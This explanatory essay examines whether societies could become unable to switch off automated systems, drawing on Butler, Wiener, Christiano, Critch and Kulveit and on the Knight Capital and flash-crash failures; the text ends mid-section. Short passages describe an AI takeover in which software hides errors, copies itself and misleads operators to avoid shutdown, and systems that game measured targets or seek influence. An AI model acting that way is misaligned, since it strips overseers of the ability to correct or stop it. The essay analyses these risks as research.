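# Could societies become unable to switch off the computer systems that run business and war?

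## What would it mean to be unable to intervene?

Critical operations are activities whose interruption quickly causes serious harm, such as payments, power supply, freight and air defence. Computer systems do much of the work in all of these, and an old argument about automation holds that societies could become unable to reverse this reliance. According to this argument, computer systems take over critical operations because they work faster and better than people, people lose the means of doing without them, and eventually nobody can intervene, even when nearly everyone agrees that somebody should.

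The last step is a forecast, and no society has reached it. Researchers can observe the earlier steps, which rest on two mechanisms. One is the speed gap, the difference between the time a system needs to act and the time people need to notice, decide and respond. The other is dependence on the system. Either one alone can prevent people from intervening. A trading program might do its damage before anyone notices. A slow and well-understood billing system might be impossible to turn off because nobody remembers how to send bills by hand.

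Effective intervention means knowing what needs changing in a system and stopping or changing it in time, without causing more harm than people can bear. A society can therefore be unable to intervene even when a system has an off switch, because people may be afraid to use the switch or may use it too late.

### Four kinds of control at one port

Imagine a container port where one program books ships and lorries into time slots, and another moves the cranes and chooses where each container stands in the yard. The port has worked like this for ten years and is cheaper and quicker than its neighbours. Then an update causes the crane program to estimate weights incorrectly, and ships begin to leave slightly out of balance.

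Someone other than the port's director may hold the legal authority to order a halt. The port may lease the terminal to an operator, the operator may rent the software from a supplier, and the contract may reserve all changes to the supplier. When people say that humans remain in charge, they usually mean legal authority. It is also the easiest kind of control to keep, since it can exist on paper long after people have lost the other kinds.

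Intervening also requires a technical means of stopping the system safely. Each crane has a red button that cuts its power. Pressing the buttons stops the cranes, but the booking program in the supplier's data centre keeps sending lorries to the yard, and by the afternoon the queue has reached the motorway. This is tight coupling, a design in which a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can isolate it. To stop the port safely, staff would have to halt the crane and booking programs in the right order and still know where thousands of containers are once the screens go dark.

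Authority and a working button help only if someone knows the port should stop. Every ship so far has sailed within its tolerances, and the crews have corrected the tilt with ballast water. The error shows up only across hundreds of sailings, in figures that the same software compiles. If a ship did list badly, staff would still have to find out whether the fault lay in the weights, the stacking rules or the crew's ballasting.

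Finally, people must be able to withstand the consequences of a halt. Suppose the director knows about the error, has the authority to order a halt and can carry one out. But the port dismissed its crane drivers years ago, and the last people who could plan a yard on paper have retired. The city's supermarkets and hospitals hold a few days' stock, so a halt would empty their shelves by the weekend, while keeping the system running might capsize a ship. She leaves it running and asks the supplier for a patch.

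A manager who keeps a useful machine running because stopping it would cause a large disruption and the risk is small has not lost control of it. A better test of control is how bad a fault would have to be before stopping the machine did less harm than leaving it on. If a port has drivers on call who can take over, a modest fault is enough. Without them, the fault would have to be worse, and in the extreme case nothing short of a catastrophe would justify stopping, because stopping would also be a catastrophe. The answer also depends on the time allowed. A port that could not survive a halt tonight might manage to phase the system out over three years while it trains new drivers.

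The threshold stays low when an operation has a fallback, meaning the staff, skills, equipment and procedures to continue without the system. A port that keeps a hundred drivers on retainer and runs manually for one day each quarter has far more control than a port that automates the same daily work but has no fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of how AI might lead to catastrophe. They argue that delegation does not amount to disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

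### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe human supervision by how directly a person is involved in the action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when a crane driver confirms every lift. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and veto, as when a supervisor follows twelve cranes on a screen and can stop any of them. With a human out of the loop, a person has no part in the action and learns of it afterward, if at all.

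People use these labels loosely. In October 2026 Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, said that all work by the command's AI agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves) was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel watch the agents do routine tasks, each machine team checks in with a human team daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If his figure is right, an agent can do about three months of one officer's work between daily check-ins. Watching the agents and reviewing their work daily is closer to "on the loop" than to approving each action. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use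 of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command intends to give the agents more autonomy gradually as they prove themselves, and that it retrains them when the checks find problems. People there still exercise control, but the label "in the loop" is a poor guide to how much.

Where people are too slow to stop a system, designers can have a machine do it. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts a system when it crosses a set limit. The port's cranes might freeze whenever the wind passes a certain speed, or whenever the program's weights differ from the weighbridge by more than five percent. This deals with the speed gap rather well. But somebody has to foresee what to measure, and a weight error of four percent would continue all year without triggering the breaker. A breaker also doesn't make a halt less disruptive, because the port still has no drivers when the cranes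 freeze.

### Stuck with a supplier, or stuck with the machines

Lock-in occurs when an arrangement is so difficult to leave that it persists even when people would prefer another. Much of what managers call lock-in is supplier lock-in, the difficulty of leaving one vendor or product. If a port cannot take its booking records to a rival firm, a law on data formats might let it switch, but it would still depend on software as much as before.

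GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide platform for commercial AI models, shows the difference between being locked into one vendor and being unable to work without AI. In February 2026, BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* quoted a defence official describing the platform as "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that by September the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini on the platform. A choice of three models eases the official's worry about vendors, but it doesn't affect whether staff could still do the work without any of them.

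The permanent version of the argument depends on a point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer regain effective intervention. It would be hard for a single port to reach that point, because it could hire drivers from another port, buy manual cranes and accept a few bad years. Its loss would be a near-term failure, meaning a harmful malfunction, accident or misuse of systems already deployed, after which recovery remains possible. The loss would be permanent only if the other ports had suffered it too, the makers of manual cranes had closed, and rebuilding took longer than the city could wait. The permanent claim is about whole societies, so no single outage can establish it.

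Researchers do not agree on whether "loss of control" should include the recoverable cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found the two most consensus-based ones at odds. The International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves recovery open. Their own scheme ranks events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

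- "deviation" causes some harm and is easy to contain;
- "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, perhaps very expensive, to contain;
- "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The port's troubles would fall under deviation or, if the city went hungry, bounded loss. The end state of the automation argument has no obvious place in the scheme, since everybody could be alive and even prosperous in it. Stix and colleagues set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both its meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining well off. They add that each step on the way there, from handing over authority to losing any way back, requires its own argument, so evidence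 for an early step is not enough to establish the last.

### Two scenarios that it resembles

In an AI takeover, a system gains power through its own strategy. The port's software would hide its errors, copy itself to other computers, or mislead the director so that she never tried to switch it off. Whether advanced systems would behave this way depends on their goals and abilities. Sienicki and Sienicki say that control over resources might help a system achieve some other aim, but that this does not mean every capable system must seek power or resist shutdown.

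Value lock-in happens when whoever controls advanced AI permanently fixes one set of values. In the port example, the owner would have excellent control and would use it to decide forever whose goods may land. The problem is that only one group could intervene.

The automation argument doesn't depend on a scheming machine or a tyrant. The software does roughly what its designers built it to do, with the usual faults, and the director wishes the city well. The most similar idea is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their labour and decisions. Correcting hostile or misdirected aims in AI systems would not solve the port's problem. Stix and colleagues make a similar point about what they call pure malfunctions, failures unrelated to a system's goals, which might still occur even if researchers worked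 out how to give AI systems the right aims.

The scenarios can reinforce one another. A society too dependent on its systems to switch them off is an easier target for a power-seeking system or person. But the evidence for each scenario is separate. Finding that a model deceives its testers, for example, is little help in judging whether a port has kept its drivers.

### How much people had handed over by late 2026

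*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June 2026. Of those at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The agents worked mostly in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which don't directly involve moving freight or supplying power.

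Only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said it made them personally more productive. This casts some doubt on the premise that systems take over because they do the job better. It also suggests that many firms could still drop their AI agents without much harm.

Newer surveys show that companies' use of AI agents is growing faster than their willingness to let agents act. In KPMG's third-quarter survey of 2,131 executives in 20 countries, 34 percent reported significant use of agents by their staff, up from 25 percent in the first quarter, according to newmoney's *KPMG*. In November the trade publisher PYMNTS reported that 89 percent of large US companies used agentic AI, but only 20 percent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Firms can also become less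 permissive. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of firms that let agents change live software on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Such a large change in one month may partly reflect who answered.

There are fewer figures on fallbacks, and they are less reassuring. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. Nine in ten said the ability to work with different models and providers mattered to their investment decisions, but only 7 percent had a company-wide plan for keeping operations going through a change of AI provider, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. These figures measure supplier lock-in, and a plan for working with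 no AI at all would be harder to make.

Executives expect to hand over much more to AI agents. In a Deloitte survey of 501 US business leaders, 61 percent believed that by 2030 agents would run most of their processes with little or no human involvement, and 16 percent said their processes were ready for that now, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Such forecasts should be treated with caution, because the share of respondents in McKinsey's 2025 survey who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported in 2026 that it had.

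The Pentagon has moved faster, at least in number of users. It opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, and by 22 September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used the platform, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to officials cited by Harper. A day later, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, the Pentagon's AI chief claimed up to 2 million users a week, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million. Personnel had also deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents within six months, according to a June count by the office in charge, CDAO (2026), which has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Early users praised the platform mainly for help with memos, slides and award packages. Losing that help for a week would inconvenience many people, but it would not by itself prevent an air defence battery from firing.

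## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

The argument is older than the computer and came from several people. Samuel Butler, writing about steam engines, explained why people might be unable to give up their machines. Norbert Wiener, writing about programs that played checkers, explained why people might notice a machine's mistake too late. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have tried to explain why a whole economy of useful systems might stop serving the people who depend on it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

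### More people than the old methods could feed

In *Erewhon* (1872), a novel by the English writer Samuel Butler, the narrator visits a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. A scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", had persuaded them that machines evolve much as animals do and will one day rank as far above people as people rank above beasts. The idea began as an article, "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863.

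In the chapter *The Machines*, the scholar argues that people have come to depend on steam power and would not return to their earlier way of life if they suddenly gave it up. Steam had let the population grow, so losing it would be like doubling the population overnight with no extra food. He predicts "a general breakup and time of anarchy such as has never been known". This could happen even if everyone remembered the old methods perfectly, because horses and hand looms that once supplied ten million people cannot supply twenty million.

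Butler also noticed that an off switch may matter little to the person holding it. The scholar observes that an engine driver can stop his train whenever he likes, but he only likes to stop at stations that others have chosen, or when something blocks the line. His employers provide his food and warmth, and he would lose both if he stopped on a whim. Butler used the driver in a joke about free will, but the driver's position resembles that of the port director in the previous section, who could halt her cranes but had strong reasons not to.

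Some Erewhonians thought people had nothing to fear as long as they remained useful to the machines. The machines would treat people well, they said, because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Most people would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing more cheaply, and the change would be too gradual to cause a sudden shock to anyone's pride. Nobody in the chapter asks what would happen once people stopped being useful, which is the central question in modern versions of the argument.

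The scholar proposed destroying every improvement of the previous three hundred years and bearing the suffering, and the Erewhonians followed his advice. In the book that first set out the dependence argument, then, a society did switch its machines off. Butler was writing satire and offered no evidence that a real society would do the same, or that it would survive. He also gave the other side a good reply, through a rival author in Erewhon who describes machines as extra limbs. A man with a spade has lengthened his arm. People depend on their legs too, and nobody thinks their legs have enslaved them. Dependence becomes a problem of control only if the machine stops doing what its user wants, and there is no reason to expect that of a spade.

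### Learning too late that a machine should stop

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave a reason why people might lose control of a machine that has no will of its own. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He wanted to refute the comforting and still common belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, so they can always step in and change it.

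His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. The simplest game-playing machines gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically analyzed its past games to calculate which weights would have fitted the games it won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, who could not foresee its moves despite having put in everything it started with.

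Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But understanding takes time, and a fast machine may finish its task first. He wrote that human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can no longer sense the position of his limbs. The patient falls despite having the strength to stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but lack the information he needs to know that he should use it.

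Wiener's business example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles pile up, and the owner is bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A weekly walk through the warehouse would have saved him. The speed gap arises because people check too seldom and news travels too slowly, not because events outpace human reflexes, so better reporting could close it. The owner loses his business, but his customers can buy bottles elsewhere, a limit of the example that Wiener did not discuss.

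No such recovery is possible in his military example. Wiener thought it quite possible that engineers would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train such a machine on war games, because enough real wars to train it would already have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. This was conjecture, though Wiener believed that automatic devices which did not learn were "probably already in use" in this field. He gave no details.

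The two machines fail in the same way, because each pursues a written goal that resembles the real one but does not match it. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that its goal is what they really want. He said less about why people could not simply go back. The bottle maker, for example, would gladly have switched off his factory if he had known in time. Wiener mentioned Butler's prophecy and thought that it came closer to being fulfilled as machines improved, but he added nothing to Butler's account of dependence.

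### Institutions built around the machine

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written one of the first chatbots, returned to the subject of dependence in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once people have integrated it so thoroughly that they cannot remove it without "fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was almost a tautology, but thought it worth stating as a reminder that bringing computers into an activity might be an irreversible commitment.

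In his book, Weizenbaum argued that banks and stock markets could have coped without computers, and that they became unable to do without them because of how they chose to grow afterwards. Enthusiasts claimed instead that computers had arrived just in time to save institutions overwhelmed by paperwork. Weizenbaum had already mocked the standard essay in which the social order would have collapsed without the computer revolution, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972).

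A bank might buy a computer to do the sums its clerks already do. In the first year, it could return the machine and lose very little. Over the next twenty years, it might close most of its branches, offer accounts whose interest changes by the hour and promise payment within seconds. By then, rehiring clerks would not restore the service, because clerks never provided it. The bank would depend on the computer because it had spent twenty years redesigning itself, even if the machine was never especially good. Giving up the computer is therefore easiest near the start, when few people see any reason to do so.

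Weizenbaum's readers have connected this with Wiener's worry about understanding. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about Weizenbaum's thought, describes systems that people designed to support human judgement, but which became indispensable as they grew beyond their users' understanding. Still, the argument is nearly a tautology, so showing that a particular institution, such as a bank, has reached this state requires examining that institution.

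The best-known statement that joins these steps together comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber and whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. In 1995 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published his manifesto under duress, in the hope of ending the attacks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted part of it in a book, where Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it. The passage troubled Joy before he learned who had written it. Joy (2000) reprinted it in his *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*.

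Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. He argues that people would gradually let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions brought better results. He thinks it unlikely that people would deliberately hand over power, and he does not claim that the machines would seize it. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines would be in effective control. People would then depend on the machines so heavily that they could not switch them off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

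This version of the argument relies on complexity, whereas Wiener's relied on speed, and the difference affects which remedies could work. A person can thoroughly check a fast but simple program given a year to study it, but even unlimited time would not be enough to check a system too complicated for anyone to follow.

Kaczynski asserts much of this without arguing for it. He assumes that machines are better at everything, and he gives no reason to think that switching them off would be as deadly as he says. He doesn't predict what the machines would do once they were in control, because he thinks it is impossible to guess. He concludes that humanity would be at their mercy, which could be true even if they treated everyone well. If people kept control of the machines instead, he writes, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work. That outcome is closer to value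 lock-in than to a society that nobody can steer.

Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it. His own fears were mostly about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could cause unlimited harm. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy did not think humanity had gone too far to change course, but he thought the last chance was approaching quickly.

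Kaczynski's crimes are no reason to accept or reject the argument. Butler had published its most important step, that stopping the machines would be ruinous, more than a century before Kaczynski did.

### Why useful systems might stop serving people

Butler, Weizenbaum and Kaczynski mostly explain why people could not stop their machines, and say much less about why people would need to. Three more recent accounts offer reasons for needing to stop them.

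Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that it is easier to train a system to improve something people can measure than something they care about but can't measure. For example, a city wants less crime, but it can count only the crimes that people report. A system that is very good at lowering the count may do so by discouraging reports rather than preventing crimes. At present, people often notice such problems and change the measure. Christiano worries that systems will become much better at reaching the measured target than people are at noticing what they have lost. Companies would report profits and cities would report safety, but those figures would gradually stop reflecting anything people valued.

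Wiener's bottle factory already had this fault, since it counted bottles when the owner wanted profit. Christiano extended it from one factory to most of society. If one bottle maker goes bankrupt, it has competitors that use better measures, but if every institution relies on similar systems and measures, there may be no healthy institution left to copy. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls his description of this outcome as humanity "going out with a whimper". The other half of Christiano's essay describes systems that seek influence for themselves, and a society that could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Because that half assumes systems with their own aims, it belongs largely with the takeover scenarios.

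Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described a "production web" in 2021. In his scenario, software first recommends profitable decisions to managers. Firms that follow the advice do well, and those that also let the software carry out the decisions do better, because they can negotiate and deliver faster than firms that wait for a person. Automated mining, construction and manufacturing companies begin to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they can supply all their own needs, and they keep expanding production whether or not people benefit. By the time people agree that this is harming them, they depend so heavily on the companies' facilities for basic needs that nobody can shut the facilities down.

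Critch's main addition was competition. In his story, any company's board could order it to slow down, but the company would then lose its business to faster rivals, and the web of companies would carry on almost unchanged. No single machine runs the web, so people couldn't stop it by switching one off. This helps explain why a group of people might fail to stop even if they all want to, which neither Wiener's lone factory owner nor Kaczynski's drifting society really shows.

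But this is a story, and it depends heavily on governments failing to restrain the companies. Real companies need land, electricity, permits and courts that enforce their contracts. A government that controls these things can slow down every company at the same time, so that none gains by holding out. For the web to escape control, governments would have to be unwilling or unable to act, or in competition with one another themselves.

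Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most systematic attempt to explain why governments might not act. They draw on Christiano's essay and on a version of the production web that Critch later published with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They observe that economies and states serve people fairly well today, and ask what keeps it that way. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The less obvious part is that institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they have to take some account of what people want.

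A government needs workers who earn enough to tax, officials who carry out its orders and soldiers who obey. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to consider what his soldiers will tolerate. If AI systems replaced these workers, officials and soldiers, the government could collect its revenue and keep order without anyone's cooperation. Citizens might have the same legal rights as before, but the government would have one less reason to respect those rights.

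According to Kulveit and colleagues, two further processes would make this worse. Some institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, and AI systems might pursue those profits more effectively than people do. Losses of influence in one area would also spread to others. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to shape laws in their favour, and a culture increasingly produced by AI systems might make the arrangement seem normal. People usually recover from a loss in one area by using their influence in another, as workers without money have used their votes. If all their sources of influence weakened together, they might have no way to recover. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be effectively irreversible and might leave people unable to secure even their own survival.

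No system in this account has to scheme or rebel, as 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also stresses. The account is an argument about incentives, and the researchers did not test it by experiment. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version in 2025 as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress.

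The strength of this account depends on how much institutions behave well because they need people. Many countries treat pensioners rather well even though they no longer work, which seems to count against it. But pensioners vote, and they have children who work and pay taxes, so their treatment may depend on the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Governments that live on oil revenue may be a closer comparison, since they need less from their taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about how far this makes such governments less answerable to their citizens, and these governments still need human soldiers and officials. No country has yet been able to run without needing its people, so nobody can directly observe how the government of such a country would behave.

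### The argument in six premises

Put together, these accounts give an argument with six premises:

1. Delegation pays. Organisations that hand work to computer systems get better or cheaper results than those that do not, so they hand over more.
2. Speed prevents checking. The systems act before people can notice a mistake, understand it and respond.
3. Fallback decays. The means of working without the systems disappear, or become too small for the work.
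4. Stopping becomes ruinous. A halt would do more harm than almost any fault it could correct.
5. The systems' course departs from human interests. They do things, on a large scale, that people would stop if they could.
6. The loss is permanent. People cannot regain effective intervention by any route, including a slow one.

If all six are true of a society's critical operations, that society can no longer switch off the computer systems that run them. Every author defends some of the six better than others.

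Critch gives the fullest support for the premise that delegation is beneficial, with a story in which firms that hold back lose their customers. Butler's complacent Erewhonians point more simply to cheaper food and clothing. Wiener and Weizenbaum largely take the benefits for granted, and Kaczynski guarantees them by supposing that machines are better at everything. The McKinsey earnings figures in the previous section are a reason to treat this premise with some caution.

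Only Wiener clearly argues that speed prevents people from checking what the machines do. Kaczynski's and Christiano's arguments rely on complexity, and Critch uses speed mainly to explain why automated firms outcompete others.

The argument assumes that societies would lose the ability to work without the machines, but the writers who make it say surprisingly little about how. Butler says the old methods survive but cannot feed the larger population, and Weizenbaum says institutions change until the old methods no longer fit them. Neither describes how an organisation loses its trained staff, or how long it would take to train new ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to replace human workers, but that does not by itself show that the workers could never return. Researchers can investigate this premise directly by asking companies and armies what they could still do by hand.

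Of the four writers, only Butler explains why stopping the machines would be ruinous. He says the population has grown too large to live by its old means of support. Weizenbaum makes ruin part of the definition of a thoroughly integrated system. Kaczynski asserts that stopping would be ruinous without explaining why, and Critch makes it part of his story.

Wiener and Christiano argue that the systems could depart from human interests because people specify goals badly, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would happen mainly because institutions need people less and less. Butler's scholar assumes that machines will keep evolving until they rule. Kaczynski refuses to guess how the machines would behave.

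The claim that the dependence would be permanent has the weakest support. The Erewhonians reversed theirs, Wiener's factory owner ruined only himself, and Joy thought there was still time. Weizenbaum raised the possibility of an irreversible commitment but did not show that anyone had made one. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason the dependence could be permanent, which is that people would lose economic, political and cultural influence at the same time, but they cannot point to a whole society where this has happened.

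The first four premises can be true while the last two are false. Suppose the port's software saves money, acts too fast for anyone to check each move, has replaced all the drivers and could not stop tonight without emptying the city's shops. The cranes may still load every ship correctly. The city then depends heavily on a system that does what its residents want, as it depends on its water pumps. If the software does begin to misload ships, a slow phase-out may still be possible. The system's course would then have departed from human interests, but the loss would be temporary.

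So dependence makes a bad turn harder to correct, but something else has to cause it. Kulveit and colleagues propose the closest link between the two. If institutions serve people because they need people's work, replacing the workers would remove both the fallback and the reason to serve them, so the premises about decay and departure would tend to come true together. If institutions serve people mainly because of votes, laws and ownership, a society could lose its fallback and keep its influence. The argument can be no more probable than its least probable premise, which for most of these authors is permanence.

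## When do business systems act too fast for people to stop them?

Of the six premises, the claim that speed prevents checking is the easiest to put into numbers. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, then:

damage before a stop = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

A fault that costs $1 million a minute and runs for one minute does about as much damage as a fault that costs $1,000 a day and runs unnoticed for three years. The damage therefore depends on how long a fault runs as well as how fast the machine acts. Wiener's bottle factory was slow, but it still ruined its owner because nobody checked the warehouse.

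Some faults do harm faster as they spread. If the rate of harm doubles every minute, stopping the fault after five minutes instead of ten avoids about 97 percent of the damage, compared with half if the rate were steady. Other faults do all their harm in one step, as when a program deletes the only copy of a file. People can't react in time to stop these, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

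### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made millions of trades by mistake and lost more than $460 million on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened that morning in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

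A technician who was copying new software to eight servers had missed one. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order happened to switch it on. The old program split each customer's order into many small ones and sent them to the market until a counter showed that the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped when an order was filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

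Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to about $10 million a minute.

| Time until the stop | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.17 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

Stopping after one minute would have saved about $450 million. This is a rough figure, since nobody has published the loss minute by minute. The first minute may well have cost less than the average minute, because Knight's engineers later made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, apparently thinking it was the cause. Those servers then began to run the old program too.

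Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, so the trades did not come too fast for anyone to notice. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system had also sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong. Their risk-monitoring screen did not show the limits on each account, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account that was filling up held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight also had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the bug while the system kept trading. A simple rule, such as disconnecting whenever nobody can explain a position within two minutes, would have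 let people stop the system by hand at a small fraction of the cost.

A computer could have stopped it even sooner. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on that account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block would have acted within about a second. According to the SEC, Knight already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. A halt would have caused little disruption for everyone else, since the faulty system carried only about 1 percent of US share trading and customers could have used other brokers.

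### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Unlike the Knight failure, in which one firm's program went wrong, the flash crash two years earlier came from the way programs at many firms reacted to one another. Those programs did roughly what their owners had intended. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets.

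Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had also dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the group had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

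High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They seldom hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to get rid of what they had just bought. Their trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

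By 2:45 the high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, halted trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers a moment to come back, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices climbed.

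Five seconds is too short for a committee to meet, or for most people to read a screen and decide what to do. The only human judgement in that halt came from the people who had written the rule beforehand. The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is mostly the striking timing, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause.

A different set of automatic stops made matters worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. These systems paused at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms left the market. Others traded by hand but could cover only some of their usual shares because volume had risen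 nearly tenfold.

Sell orders kept arriving, but there were hardly any buyers. Some orders were matched with placeholder offers that firms had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price, so shares changed hands for a penny, or for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below their earlier levels. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled all these trades after the market closed. The main indices ended the day about 3 percent down.

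The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, so neither side gained or lost, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left sellers. A halt that makes sense for each firm can therefore do harm when many firms halt at once, and a designer who tests only one firm's system would never see the problem.

Some of the official account is in dispute. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) recounts that the market data firm Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the data feeds. Nanex also found that the mutual fund did most of its selling after the price had hit bottom, and so could hardly have caused the fall. By the regulators' own count, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold more than half during the recovery. Either way, machines were reacting to one another, and the price fell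 too fast for people to work out the cause as it happened.

### Price moves shorter than a human reaction

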